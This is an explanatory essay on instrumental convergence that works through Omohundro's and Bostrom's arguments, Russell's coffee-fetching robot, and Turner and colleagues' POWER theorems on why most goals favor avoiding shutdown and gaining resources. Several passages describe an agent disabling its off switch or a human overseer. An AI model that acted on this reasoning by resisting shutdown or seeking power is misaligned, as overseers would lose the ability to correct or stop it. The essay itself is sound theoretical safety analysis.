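# Why most goals would favor survival and resources: unequal options in an agent's environment

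## The claim that most goals favor survival and resources

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The standard examples are staying in operation and gathering resources. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that paints fences have different goals, but both have to be running to achieve them, and both can use electricity. An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps reach a further goal. It is convergent when agents with most of the goals under consideration share it. The thesis matters to people who study artificial intelligence because it seems to let them make predictions about machines whose goals nobody yet knows.

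One explanation for why most goals would favor survival and resources is based on the agent's environment rather than its psychology. An agent can bring about many different futures from some situations but very few from others, such as being switched off. If goals are spread widely over the possible futures, most of them will favor a future that the agent can reach only from a situation with many options.

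### The original statements

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early statement of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

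In the conference talk, which he later published as a transcript, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off or destroys it, it plays no more chess. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, so it will act to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Omohundro also named space, time, free energy and matter as resources, and held that having more of them helps with almost all goals. A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors as resources the robot would want.

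In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis. He argued that attaining several things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this thesis contains an inference from the claim that survival would be useful to an agent to the separate claim that the agent will pursue it.

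Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself in many scenarios, because it can make success more likely if it is still around. The agent need not value its own existence. Bostrom therefore disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

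Bostrom made a stronger but conditional claim about resources. Given mature technology, matter and energy can be turned to almost any purpose, and even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could use more of them to keep checking that it had made 32. But this holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gives up nothing it cares about to get them. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or that arrives after its competitors have taken everything. Survival has exceptions too, since software that can copy itself freely need not care about any particular copy.

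The best-known version of the claim comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell spelled out the reasoning in lecture slides: the robot must fetch the coffee, it cannot do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch.

The coffee argument, like the chess example, shows only that an agent can't achieve one particular goal if it is switched off. Other goals may not require staying on. A robot built to minimize a household's electricity use might do best by switching itself off. So the claim is defensible only for most goals, and supporting it requires some way of counting them.

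### Goals and environments in a form that allows counting

Economists describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome based on its desirability. The formal work on instrumental convergence mostly uses a similar function, the reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the agent's world. Engineers also use "reward" for a signal that adjusts a system during training, but here a reward function is only a way to write down a goal.

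Describing the environment separately from the goal makes the question tractable, because one can then hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. A coffee robot can illustrate all the parts.

- A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, as fine as the model distinguishes: "in the kitchen, cup full, power on".
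- An action is something the agent can do in a state: walk to the office.
- The transition probabilities give the chances of each next state: the walk ends at the office 95 times in 100 and in a spill the other 5.
- The reward function stands for the goal: 1 for any state in which the full cup is on the desk, 0 for the rest.
- A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state: if the cup is empty, go to the machine; if it is full, go to the office.
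- The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now: with γ = 0.9, coffee in one step is worth 0.9 and coffee in two steps 0.81.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters, for example because a battery has been draining, the modeler has to include the battery level in the state. An optimal policy earns the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. An absorbing or terminal state is one that the agent never leaves once it enters, and modelers often represent shutdown this way. An agent that stays forever in a state that gives reward r at each step collects r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 100r when γ = 0.99. So for a patient agent, one with γ close to 1, the state it ends up in matters far more than the rewards it collects on the way.

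In a 2019 public exchange with other AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy MDP in which the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some small probability of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct. If p is the chance of shutdown before the coffee arrives, pressing the button raises the chance of success from 1 − p to 1, so pressing is optimal for any p above zero. But this assumes that pressing has no downside. If it delays the coffee by one step, the coffee's value is multiplied by the discount factor γ, and pressing is better only when γ is greater than 1 − p. An agent with γ = 0.99 would not press the button if the shutdown risk were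 half a percent.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied in the same exchange that the incentive ends once the coffee has arrived, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Both replies question which goals and environments are worth modeling, but neither finds a mistake in the toy model. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later commentary, argues that both camps should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and one's beliefs about what goal the agent may have.

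### The fork

In the simplest environment where that probability is interesting, the agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a single permanent outcome, "off", and the other to a room from which the agent can go on to any one of k permanent outcomes, such as spending the rest of time painting fences, proving theorems or playing chess. These k + 1 outcomes are all absorbing states. The agent is patient and cares only about which one it ends up in.

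Now suppose that nothing is known about the agent's goal, and treat every ranking of the k + 1 endings, from best to worst, as equally likely. There are (k + 1)! such rankings. In k! of them "off" comes first, because the other k endings can then follow in any order. So "off" is the favorite with probability k!/(k + 1)!, which is 1/(k + 1), and the agent's favorite lies beyond the open door with probability

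k/(k + 1).

With three outcomes beyond the open door, there are 24 ways to rank those outcomes and "off". "Off" comes first in six of them, so the open door is the better choice for the other 18, or 3/4 of the rankings. The share rises to 90 percent with nine outcomes beyond the door and 99 percent with 99.

The calculation doesn't assume that the agent wants to live. Each of the four endings, including "off", is the favorite in a quarter of the rankings. Most rankings favor the door away from "off" only because it leads to three endings, while the other door leads to one. If "off" and chess changed places, so that shutdown was one of the three endings and chess was alone, 3/4 of the rankings would favor the door with shutdown behind it.

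Changing the layout confirms this. If one door leads only to "off" and the other only to chess, then k = 1 and the share of rankings that favor the open door drops to one half. Shutdown is still permanent, and the agent is as clever and patient as before. The change removes only the option asymmetry, the difference in how many futures the two doors leave open. An "option" here is a future course of events that the agent can bring about by some policy. This differs from an available action, since a room with ten levers that all do the same thing offers ten actions but one option.

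The fraction k/(k + 1) is the share of goals that favor the open door, however slightly, so even a small delay beyond the door can reduce that share. Suppose that rewards for the endings are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that the room beyond the open door gives no reward, and that passing through it takes one step. A goal then favors the open door only if the reward for its best ending beyond the room, multiplied by γ, exceeds the reward for "off". The share of goals that meet this condition is γ·k/(k + 1). For k = 3, it is about 74 percent when γ = 0.99, but only 37.5 percent when γ = 0.5, in which case most goals favor "off".

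A similar argument applies to resources. Suppose a robot car can drive to any of four towns and stay there, but can reach only the nearest without filling its tank. For three quarters of the possible rankings of the towns, the car needs fuel to reach its favorite. For the other quarter it doesn't, but it loses nothing by filling up if fuel is free. Free resources only add to what an agent can reach, so no ranking gives it a reason to refuse them. At the fork, however, a quarter of the rankings give the agent a positive reason to choose "off", because surviving rules out being off for good.

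The fork simplifies examples in the literature. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent at "a fork in the road" where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. It proves that the action leading to the larger set is optimal for most reward functions, under a precise definition of "most" that does not require all rankings to be equally likely. A companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives the case k = 2, in which the agent can have candy now or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. If the agent is patient, two thirds of the goals favor waiting. The essay now opens with a 2023 note in which its author stands by the narrow technical claims but calls the piece "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents what reward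 functions do in training. The mathematics is sound, but applying it to trained systems takes a further argument.

### Three premises

The thesis that unequal options explain why most goals favor survival and resources depends on three premises, each of which is tested in the following sections.

1. Some states leave many more outcomes reachable than others do.
2. Goals are spread evenly enough over outcomes for the number of outcomes to matter.
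3. The real world has this layout, with shutdown and poverty on the side that leaves few outcomes reachable.

At the fork, the premise about reachable outcomes is a matter of counting, because the description of the fork fixes the list of endings in advance. In other cases, someone has to decide which differences make two outcomes distinct, and a more detailed description of what happens after shutdown would give the "off" door more than one ending.

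Even when the list of outcomes is settled, the number of outcomes can be irrelevant. Suppose that designers choose goals with care, and that 90 percent of the goals they choose rank "off" as the best ending whenever the agent faces this choice. Then staying on is right for 10 percent of them, whether it leads to three possible outcomes or three million. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals of real systems are not drawn at random. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

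The premise about the real world matters most in practice. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, another essay in the same series, asserts that an agent can do trillions of things if it stays alive and not much otherwise, so nearly every variant of every goal will make survival optimal. If that layout is right, the fork's arithmetic supports the conclusion, since k/(k + 1) is very close to 1 when k is in the trillions. But the layout depends on the situation and can change. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible. Driving to the nearest airport is almost always the right start. If the same traveler has a private jet that can take off from anywhere, there is no longer a reason to drive to the airport, even though the possible destinations are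 the same.

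## What it means for a state to leave more outcomes reachable

We can compare the two doors at the fork by counting the endings each leads to. Most environments have no such list of endings, because an agent may pass through many states, return to some of them and never settle anywhere. Turner and colleagues therefore compare whole courses of events, which lets them say exactly when one state leaves more options open than another.

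Having more options is different from having more actions, as the room with ten identical levers shows. It is also different from having more wealth or a longer life. Wealth adds options only when it buys something that was out of reach before, so a second tank of fuel adds no options for a driver who can already get to every town. A machine that has to pass through a hundred rooms in a fixed order before it shuts down has a long life but only one option.

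### Visit distributions

A visit distribution lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. The entry for a state is the probability that the agent is in that state at step t, multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all steps. The value of a policy for a goal is each state's entry times that state's reward, summed over all states. Two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every reward function, so they count as one option.

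Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right, or step straight into a terminal state. Going right leads to two states, here called R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either one or move between them. Going left leads to L1 and L2, but the agent can stay only in L1. From L2, it has to return to L1 on the next step.

Suppose the agent is in R1 and γ = 0.9. Staying there forever gives a visit distribution of 10 for R1 and 0 for R2. Moving to R2 and staying there gives 1 and 9. Alternating between them gives about 5.26 and 4.74. If R1 has reward 0.2 and R2 has reward 0.8, these policies are worth 2, 7.4 and about 4.84.

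Alternating is never the single best policy, whatever the rewards. Its visit distribution is a weighted average of the other two (about 47 percent "stay" and 53 percent "move"), so its value is the same weighted average of their values and can't exceed the larger one. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated and ignore it, because no goal gives the agent a reason to choose it over everything else. In L1, by contrast, alternating is the only way to visit L2 repeatedly, so some goals make it uniquely best.

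L1 and R1 therefore have two non-dominated visit distributions each, but R1 leaves more outcomes reachable. From R1 the agent can do everything it could do from L1, with the states renamed, and it can also settle in the other state. Turner and colleagues say that one state has "more options" than another when its set of visit distributions contains a copy of the other's non-dominated ones, and also a non-dominated one outside that copy.

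For a very patient agent, only the long run matters. As γ approaches 1, a visit distribution multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. This limit is called a recurrent state distribution. Six are possible from the starting state: all the time in L1, in R1, in R2 or in the terminal state, or an even split within either pair. The even split between R1 and R2 is again dominated, which leaves five. The fork has k + 1 recurrent state distributions, each with all its weight on one ending, so counting endings there gives the same answer as counting distributions.

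### POWER

Turner and colleagues also assign each state a number, which they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function and V*(s, γ) is its optimal value, the largest discounted total reward any policy can collect from s. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. So the core of the formula is how well an optimal agent does from s, averaged over many possible goals.

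*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the two adjustments to this average. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite for patient agents. A reward of r at every later step adds up to γr/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor turns this sum back into r, so POWER is an average reward per step.

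Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, so R1's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. Two random points cut the interval into three pieces of equal average length, so the larger one averages 2/3. By the same argument, the largest of m draws averages m/(m + 1).

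The POWER of L1 is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

At the fork, the room beyond the open door has POWER k/(k + 1), which is also the share of goals that favor the open door. The two numbers match because rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution. If each reward is instead the square of a uniform draw, the room's POWER for k = 3 falls from 3/4 to 3/5, while the share of goals stays at 3/4. Squaring lowers the reward the agent can expect, which POWER measures, but doesn't change which door each goal favors.

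*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER depends on the chosen distribution of rewards and mixes control with luck, since a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution matters. If all the reward is on the terminal state, for example, that state has the highest POWER. But when every state's reward comes from the same distribution, luck adds the same amount to each state's POWER. Any fixed policy then averages 1/2, and the extra 1/6 at R1 comes entirely from the agent's ability to choose.

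POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to reach its options. Someone could buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win when they don't know which ticket it is. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the state with three endings has POWER 3/4 and the state with two has 2/3. But an agent that has learned by trial and error will almost certainly have missed the two rare actions, so it can expect a reward of 1/2 from the state with three endings and still 2/3 from the other. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best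 one the agent knows.

### Larger sets of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares options without assigning each one a number. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can still choose from a set of lotteries. Because the agent may randomize, this set also includes any mixture of two lotteries in it.

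Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is. The distribution excludes no region of possible utility functions. It also assigns zero probability to the agent being indifferent among all outcomes. When two choices tie, the agent picks at random. Tarsney asks how such an agent chooses between a larger and a smaller set of lotteries, for four meanings of "larger".

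| Relation | What the larger set contains | How often a random agent chooses the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the smaller set, and at least one more | More often than the smaller set, but not always |
| Interiority | The whole smaller set, with room to spare around every lottery in it | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabeled, and at least one more lottery | At least as often as the smaller set |
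| Permuted interiority | A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabeled, and room to spare around every lottery in the copy | More often than the smaller set, but not always |

The proof for inclusion starts from the fact that the larger set is never worse, because it offers everything the smaller one does. The next step is to show that it is sometimes strictly better. Take a lottery that only the larger set contains. The smaller set includes all mixtures of its own lotteries, so a flat surface can separate it from the extra lottery. The direction of that surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions also rank it higher, and together these functions have positive probability. For example, one position offers a choice between outcomes A and B, and another offers A, B or C. C is the favorite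 a third of the time. Otherwise the positions tie and the agent picks between them at random, so overall it chooses the larger set with probability 2/3.

Under interiority, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers the larger set. That set extends in every direction around the agent's favorite lottery in the smaller set, so it contains a better lottery that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Suppose the smaller set contains only an even three-way gamble, while the larger set also lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 40 percent, leaving 30 percent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes prefers the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work this way, insofar as they raise the chance of success at any goal.

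The fork is a case of permuted inclusion. An agent beyond the open door can't get "off", so the room does not include what the other door offers. But it does include a copy of that offer in which "off" and chess have swapped labels. The proof relies on symmetry. A random agent is as likely to prefer a set to its relabeled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

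This result guarantees only "at least as often" because the extra lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and the probabilities 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels, the "up" lottery becomes one of the two "down" lotteries, so "down" is the larger set. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down whenever it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway. At the fork, the extra endings make a difference because each is the favorite of some agents that would otherwise have chosen "off". Permuted interiority guarantees this kind of difference. When the larger set has room to spare around the relabeled copy, some agents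 that prefer the smaller set to the copy will always choose the larger set.

### Influence without goals

Researchers in robotics and artificial life have a measure of an agent's options that doesn't depend on its goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and called it "empowerment". *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates the definition as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows, taken over all the ways of choosing the actions. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, so empowerment measures how strongly the agent's choices could influence what it later observes.

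In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the measure by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They show that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight has three bits of empowerment. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has zero, which they treat as equivalent to death. Both POWER and empowerment are lower in a terminal state than in a room with several exits.

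POWER can reflect the timing of choices when empowerment does not. Suppose a driver takes either the coast road or the mountain road and then settles in one of two towns. In one region each road leads to a different town, and in another both roads lead to both towns. In either region the driver can reach two places after any given number of steps, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon. But a driver who likes the coast road and the mountain town can have both only in the second region. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, the POWER of the starting point is 2/3 in the second region and about 0.62 in the first. Turner and colleagues give a case with this structure and add that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories could distinguish the two.

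Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a version and find a different problem. Empowerment can be higher when a person can achieve none of their goals than when they can achieve any of them. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and a robot decides which part of the environment responds. If the robot blocks the goals and enables a board of seven switches that are useless for all four, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or nine bits of empowerment. If the robot enables the goals and freezes the switches, the person can achieve any goal with certainty but has only 13 possible trajectories, or about 3.7 bits.

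Whether POWER avoids this depends on the reward functions it averages over. If only the four goal states carry reward, the switches have a POWER of zero. But if every pattern of switches gets its own random reward, a patient agent can settle in any of 128 patterns, and POWER favors the board too.

### Whether the usefulness of options is trivial

Proving that agents tend to want more options may seem empty if more options can never hurt. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it is useful, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are useful too.

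Tarsney considers this complaint against his own results on inclusion and interiority, though he notes that Gallow's definition depends on a particular agent's ends and his does not. He grants that the results are elementary but argues that they still have consequences. One is that agents may give something up for a larger set. In the 40 percent example above, an agent that gives its favorite outcome utility 1 and the others 0 would accept up to a 1/6 risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. Under interiority, every agent with preferences would accept some risk for the larger set, which is not guaranteed for free birthday candles.

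Tarsney also argues that the results cover more specific goals that people have proposed as convergent, including survival under some idealization. Information is the clearest case, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always act as if it hadn't, so learning never removes a lottery from the set available to it. He concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, and many pairs of positions can't be ranked.

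Gallow also objects to defining power as having more options because a larger set of options takes longer to think through and may provoke resentment in others. These drawbacks limit where Tarsney's results apply. An agent that faces them can no longer get exactly what the smaller set offered, so the larger set does not include the smaller one.

Most reward functions do not always favor the state with more POWER, so the link between the two is not trivial. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast to one with POWER 2/3, yet northeast is the better move for two thirds of reward functions, even when the agent is very patient. The northern state gives access to three endings, but two of them can also be reached by going northeast, and an agent that wants one of those two takes longer to get there by going north.

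## The symmetry conditions under which most goals favor more options

In some environments, a move toward more POWER is the wrong move for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favor more options when the branch with more options contains a relabeled copy of the branch with fewer. With this symmetry, they don't need the assumption, used in most of the examples so far, that rewards are independent or uniform.

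### Swaps, copies and votes

In the fork where the open door leads to two endings, chess and painting, swapping the rewards of "off" and chess produces a new goal, and swapping them again restores the old one. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all goals that result from rearranging its rewards among the states. If a goal gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, its orbit has one member for each state. If n states all have different rewards, the orbit has n! members.

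A swap can relabel options as well as rewards. Exchanging "off" and chess turns the option "be off forever" into "play chess forever". One set of options contains a copy of another when some swap turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The swap may exchange several pairs of states at once, but applying it twice must restore the original labels. For a patient agent, the options in the room beyond the open door contain a copy of the options behind the "off" door.

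Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting, within each orbit, the goals for which each action is better, leaving out ties. Most goals favor the first action if, in every orbit, it is better for at least as many goals as the second action is. This is a demanding condition because it must hold in every orbit, whatever the amounts of reward, although it is lenient enough that an even split satisfies it.

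The fork shows why most goals favor more options. Suppose the agent is patient, so that only the endings matter, and the endings have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Reward for "off" | Reward for chess | Reward for painting | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Open |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Open |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Open |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Open |

Swapping "off" and chess turns the two goals that favor "off" into the two that put chess first. The two goals that put painting first turn into each other, and both favor the open door. Four of the six goals therefore favor the open door.

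The pairing works for any rewards. If a goal favors the "off" door, "off" has a higher reward than chess or painting. Swapping the rewards for "off" and chess gives chess the highest reward, so the new goal favors the open door. Two different goals never get the same partner, because swapping back recovers the original goal. So the goals that favor "off" can't outnumber the goals that favor the open door.

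The painting option makes the majority larger, because swapping "off" with painting gives each goal that favors "off" a second, different partner, in which painting has the top reward. Turner examines how large the majority is in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. Adam Shimi's essay *From single choice to successive choices* summarizes the result: an action that allows n times as many options as another is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. At this fork n is 2, which gives the two thirds in the table.

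Beliefs about an unknown goal, expressed as a probability distribution over reward functions, also have an orbit, which contains every distribution produced by rearranging the states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the beliefs unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. The claim about most members of the orbit then becomes a claim about which action is more likely to be optimal.

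The count gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but designers don't choose goals at random. Many rearrangements are also odd goals. Someone who wants a tidy room will give similar rewards to similar states, whereas a random rearrangement scatters those rewards over unrelated states. So a majority of the orbit isn't necessarily a majority of the goals people would give a machine.

### A result for every discount factor

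Proposition 6.9 in Turner and colleagues compares two actions at a state s. Call them a, the action with more options, and b, the action with fewer. The proposition has two conditions:

1. The visit distributions of policies that take a at s contain a copy of the visit distributions of policies that take b at s.
2. From s, the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of these actions there, or an action with exactly the same effects.

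Under these conditions, a is optimal for at least as many goals as b in every orbit, at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. If b never leads back to s, the first condition also implies that a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions of reward functions. If a offers something outside the copy that is the single best choice for some goal, the same claims with a and b swapped are false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

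The environment from the previous section, with L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right, meets the conditions. For any goal that makes going left best, swapping the left states with their counterparts on the right produces a goal that makes going right best.

The fork does not meet the symmetry conditions. An agent that takes the "off" door is off after one step, but an agent that takes the open door spends a step in the room before it can play chess. A swap changes which states the agent visits but not when it visits them, so the copy isn't exact.

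This matters for the conclusion as well as the proof. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the five states (the start, the room and the three endings) have rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 in some order. The "off" door is then worth the reward for "off", and the open door is worth the average of the room's reward and the better ending's. The rewards are so uneven that if either of those two is lower than the reward for "off", the average is too. The open door is therefore better only if both are higher, which is true in 50 of the 120 arrangements. The other 70 favor "off".

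With these rewards and a patient enough agent (γ close enough to 1), the step in the room hardly counts and two thirds of the goals favor the open door again. But no γ below 1 is high enough for every orbit, because one can always spread the rewards further apart.

The copy becomes exact if a hall is added before "off", so that the agent spends one step there before it shuts down. Swapping the hall with the room, and "off" with chess, then turns the poorer branch into part of the richer one. The proposition now applies, so in every orbit, at any γ, at least as many goals favor the open door as oppose it. If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favor the open door is about 62 percent at γ = 0.5 and rises to two thirds as γ approaches 1. It falls to one half as γ approaches 0, because the choice then depends only on whether the hall or the room has the higher reward.

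Turner and colleagues suggest a more lifelike application, a robot moving through a room that contains a vase. The robot can leave the vase alone and still break it later, but it can't undo the damage once the vase is broken, so most goals should not favor breaking it immediately. This concerns only the next move, however. If the robot can end up in as many places with the vase broken as with it intact, then half the goals that give each of those endings a different value favor a broken vase in the end.

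### Results for the long run

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies at every discount factor are rare. Their other main results are easier to apply because they concern an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent doesn't mind delays, so only its long-run shares of time in each state (the recurrent state distributions) matter. The step in the room therefore no longer counts, and the fork qualifies.

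Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, both reachable from the same starting state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and the outcomes in the two sets must share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be the single best choice for some goal. If both conditions hold, then in every orbit, at least as many goals have a best outcome in the larger set as in the smaller one.

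The proof again pairs goals. Suppose a goal's best outcome is in the smaller set, with average reward v, and everything in the larger set is worse. After the swap, the copy inside the larger set contains an outcome worth v. The smaller set now has the copy's previous values, all below v. The outcomes outside both sets keep their values, none above v, because the swap doesn't affect their states. So the best outcome for the new goal is in the larger set.

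The last step fails if other outcomes share states with the two sets. Take the left side of the earlier environment together with its terminal state. The agent can stay in the terminal state, stay in L1, or alternate between L1 and L2. "Stay in L1" is an exact copy of "stay in the terminal state", yet the two are not best equally often. Among the six ways to give these three states the rewards 0, 2 and 3, staying in the terminal state is best in three and staying in L1 is best in only two. In the remaining one, L1 has the 2 and L2 has the 3, and alternating is best. Alternating competes with staying in L1 precisely when L1 has a good reward, because both outcomes include L1. If alternating is counted as part of the larger set, no outcome outside the two sets shares states with them, and each set contains the best outcome in three of the six cases.

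Real layouts often repeat, and the repetition supplies copies. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move among three similar rooms. Its long-run outcomes divide into three matching groups, one for each room. If one door led irreversibly to one room and another led irreversibly to the other two, the theorem implies that most goals would favor the second door.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place, a state in which the agent can remain forever. The smaller set contains only that resting place, and the larger set contains every other long-run outcome. Swapping the resting place with any other one that the agent can certainly reach gives the copy. The two sets together include every long-run outcome, so there is no outside outcome to overlap with them. So in every orbit, at least as many goals have a best outcome somewhere else as have one in that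 resting place. If the agent can reach a third resting place, the reverse is false.

This is true of every resting place, whether or not it involves shutdown. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle forever at the exact center, although it may well pass through the center on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so an agent that would do better elsewhere must never enter one. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, the corollary implies that most goals favor avoiding shutdown whenever the agent can reach other places to rest.

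### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They consider a position where going left means immediate death, and they keep the game's rules but ignore its score. A goal can then be any assignment of rewards to the game's states, including the "game over" screens, each of which shows the final configuration.

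Going left leads only to one particular "game over" state. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes if one counts "game over" states as Turner and colleagues do, though that way of counting is disputed. Once the game enters the immediate "game over" state, it stays there, and the player can certainly reach other such states by staying alive. By Corollary 6.14, most goals have a best outcome other than the immediate "game over" state. None of those outcomes is available after going left, so most goals favor not going left. The argument does not use the real game's scoring rules.

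The application to Pac-Man does rely on the ghosts moving predictably. In a comment on Shimi's essay, Ofer points out that the ghosts move at random only when they are blue, and that blue ghosts can't kill. The game is therefore effectively deterministic whenever the player is in danger, which Ofer calls an arbitrary quirk that the application depends on.

Suppose instead that a dangerous ghost always moved at random. The player could no longer be certain of reaching any chosen final configuration. Each policy that avoided immediate death could end in many configurations, each with some probability, and no swap can turn the certainty of dying now into such a spread of probabilities. So the corollary would not apply, even though the player would have just as much reason to think that staying alive keeps more possibilities open.

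### When the conditions fail

The theorems rest on these conditions:

- **An exact copy.** A swap must reproduce every number in the smaller set of options, including the probabilities and, in Proposition 6.9, the timing.
- **Separate branches.** The agent must not have another route to the states that the swap exchanges, or another long-run outcome that shares them.
- **Finitely many states and actions.** With infinitely many states, an orbit can be infinite, and a count of votes no longer settles which side has more.
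- **Full observability.** The agent must always know which state it is in. If the exits from the room to chess and painting have no labels, the room offers one gamble instead of two options, and with uniform rewards only half the goals favor the open door.
- **Optimality.** The agent must follow a best policy for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to many kinds of agents that don't.
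- **Average reward.** This applies only to Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14. Turner and colleagues leave the link to agents with γ slightly below 1 for future work.

Informal summaries often omit the requirement that the branches be disjoint. Shimi's essay describes the theorems as proving that most of an orbit favors an action with more "options" after it. Ofer objected that this is false without the requirement, and gave a counterexample in which one action leads to more options but most optimal policies take the other.

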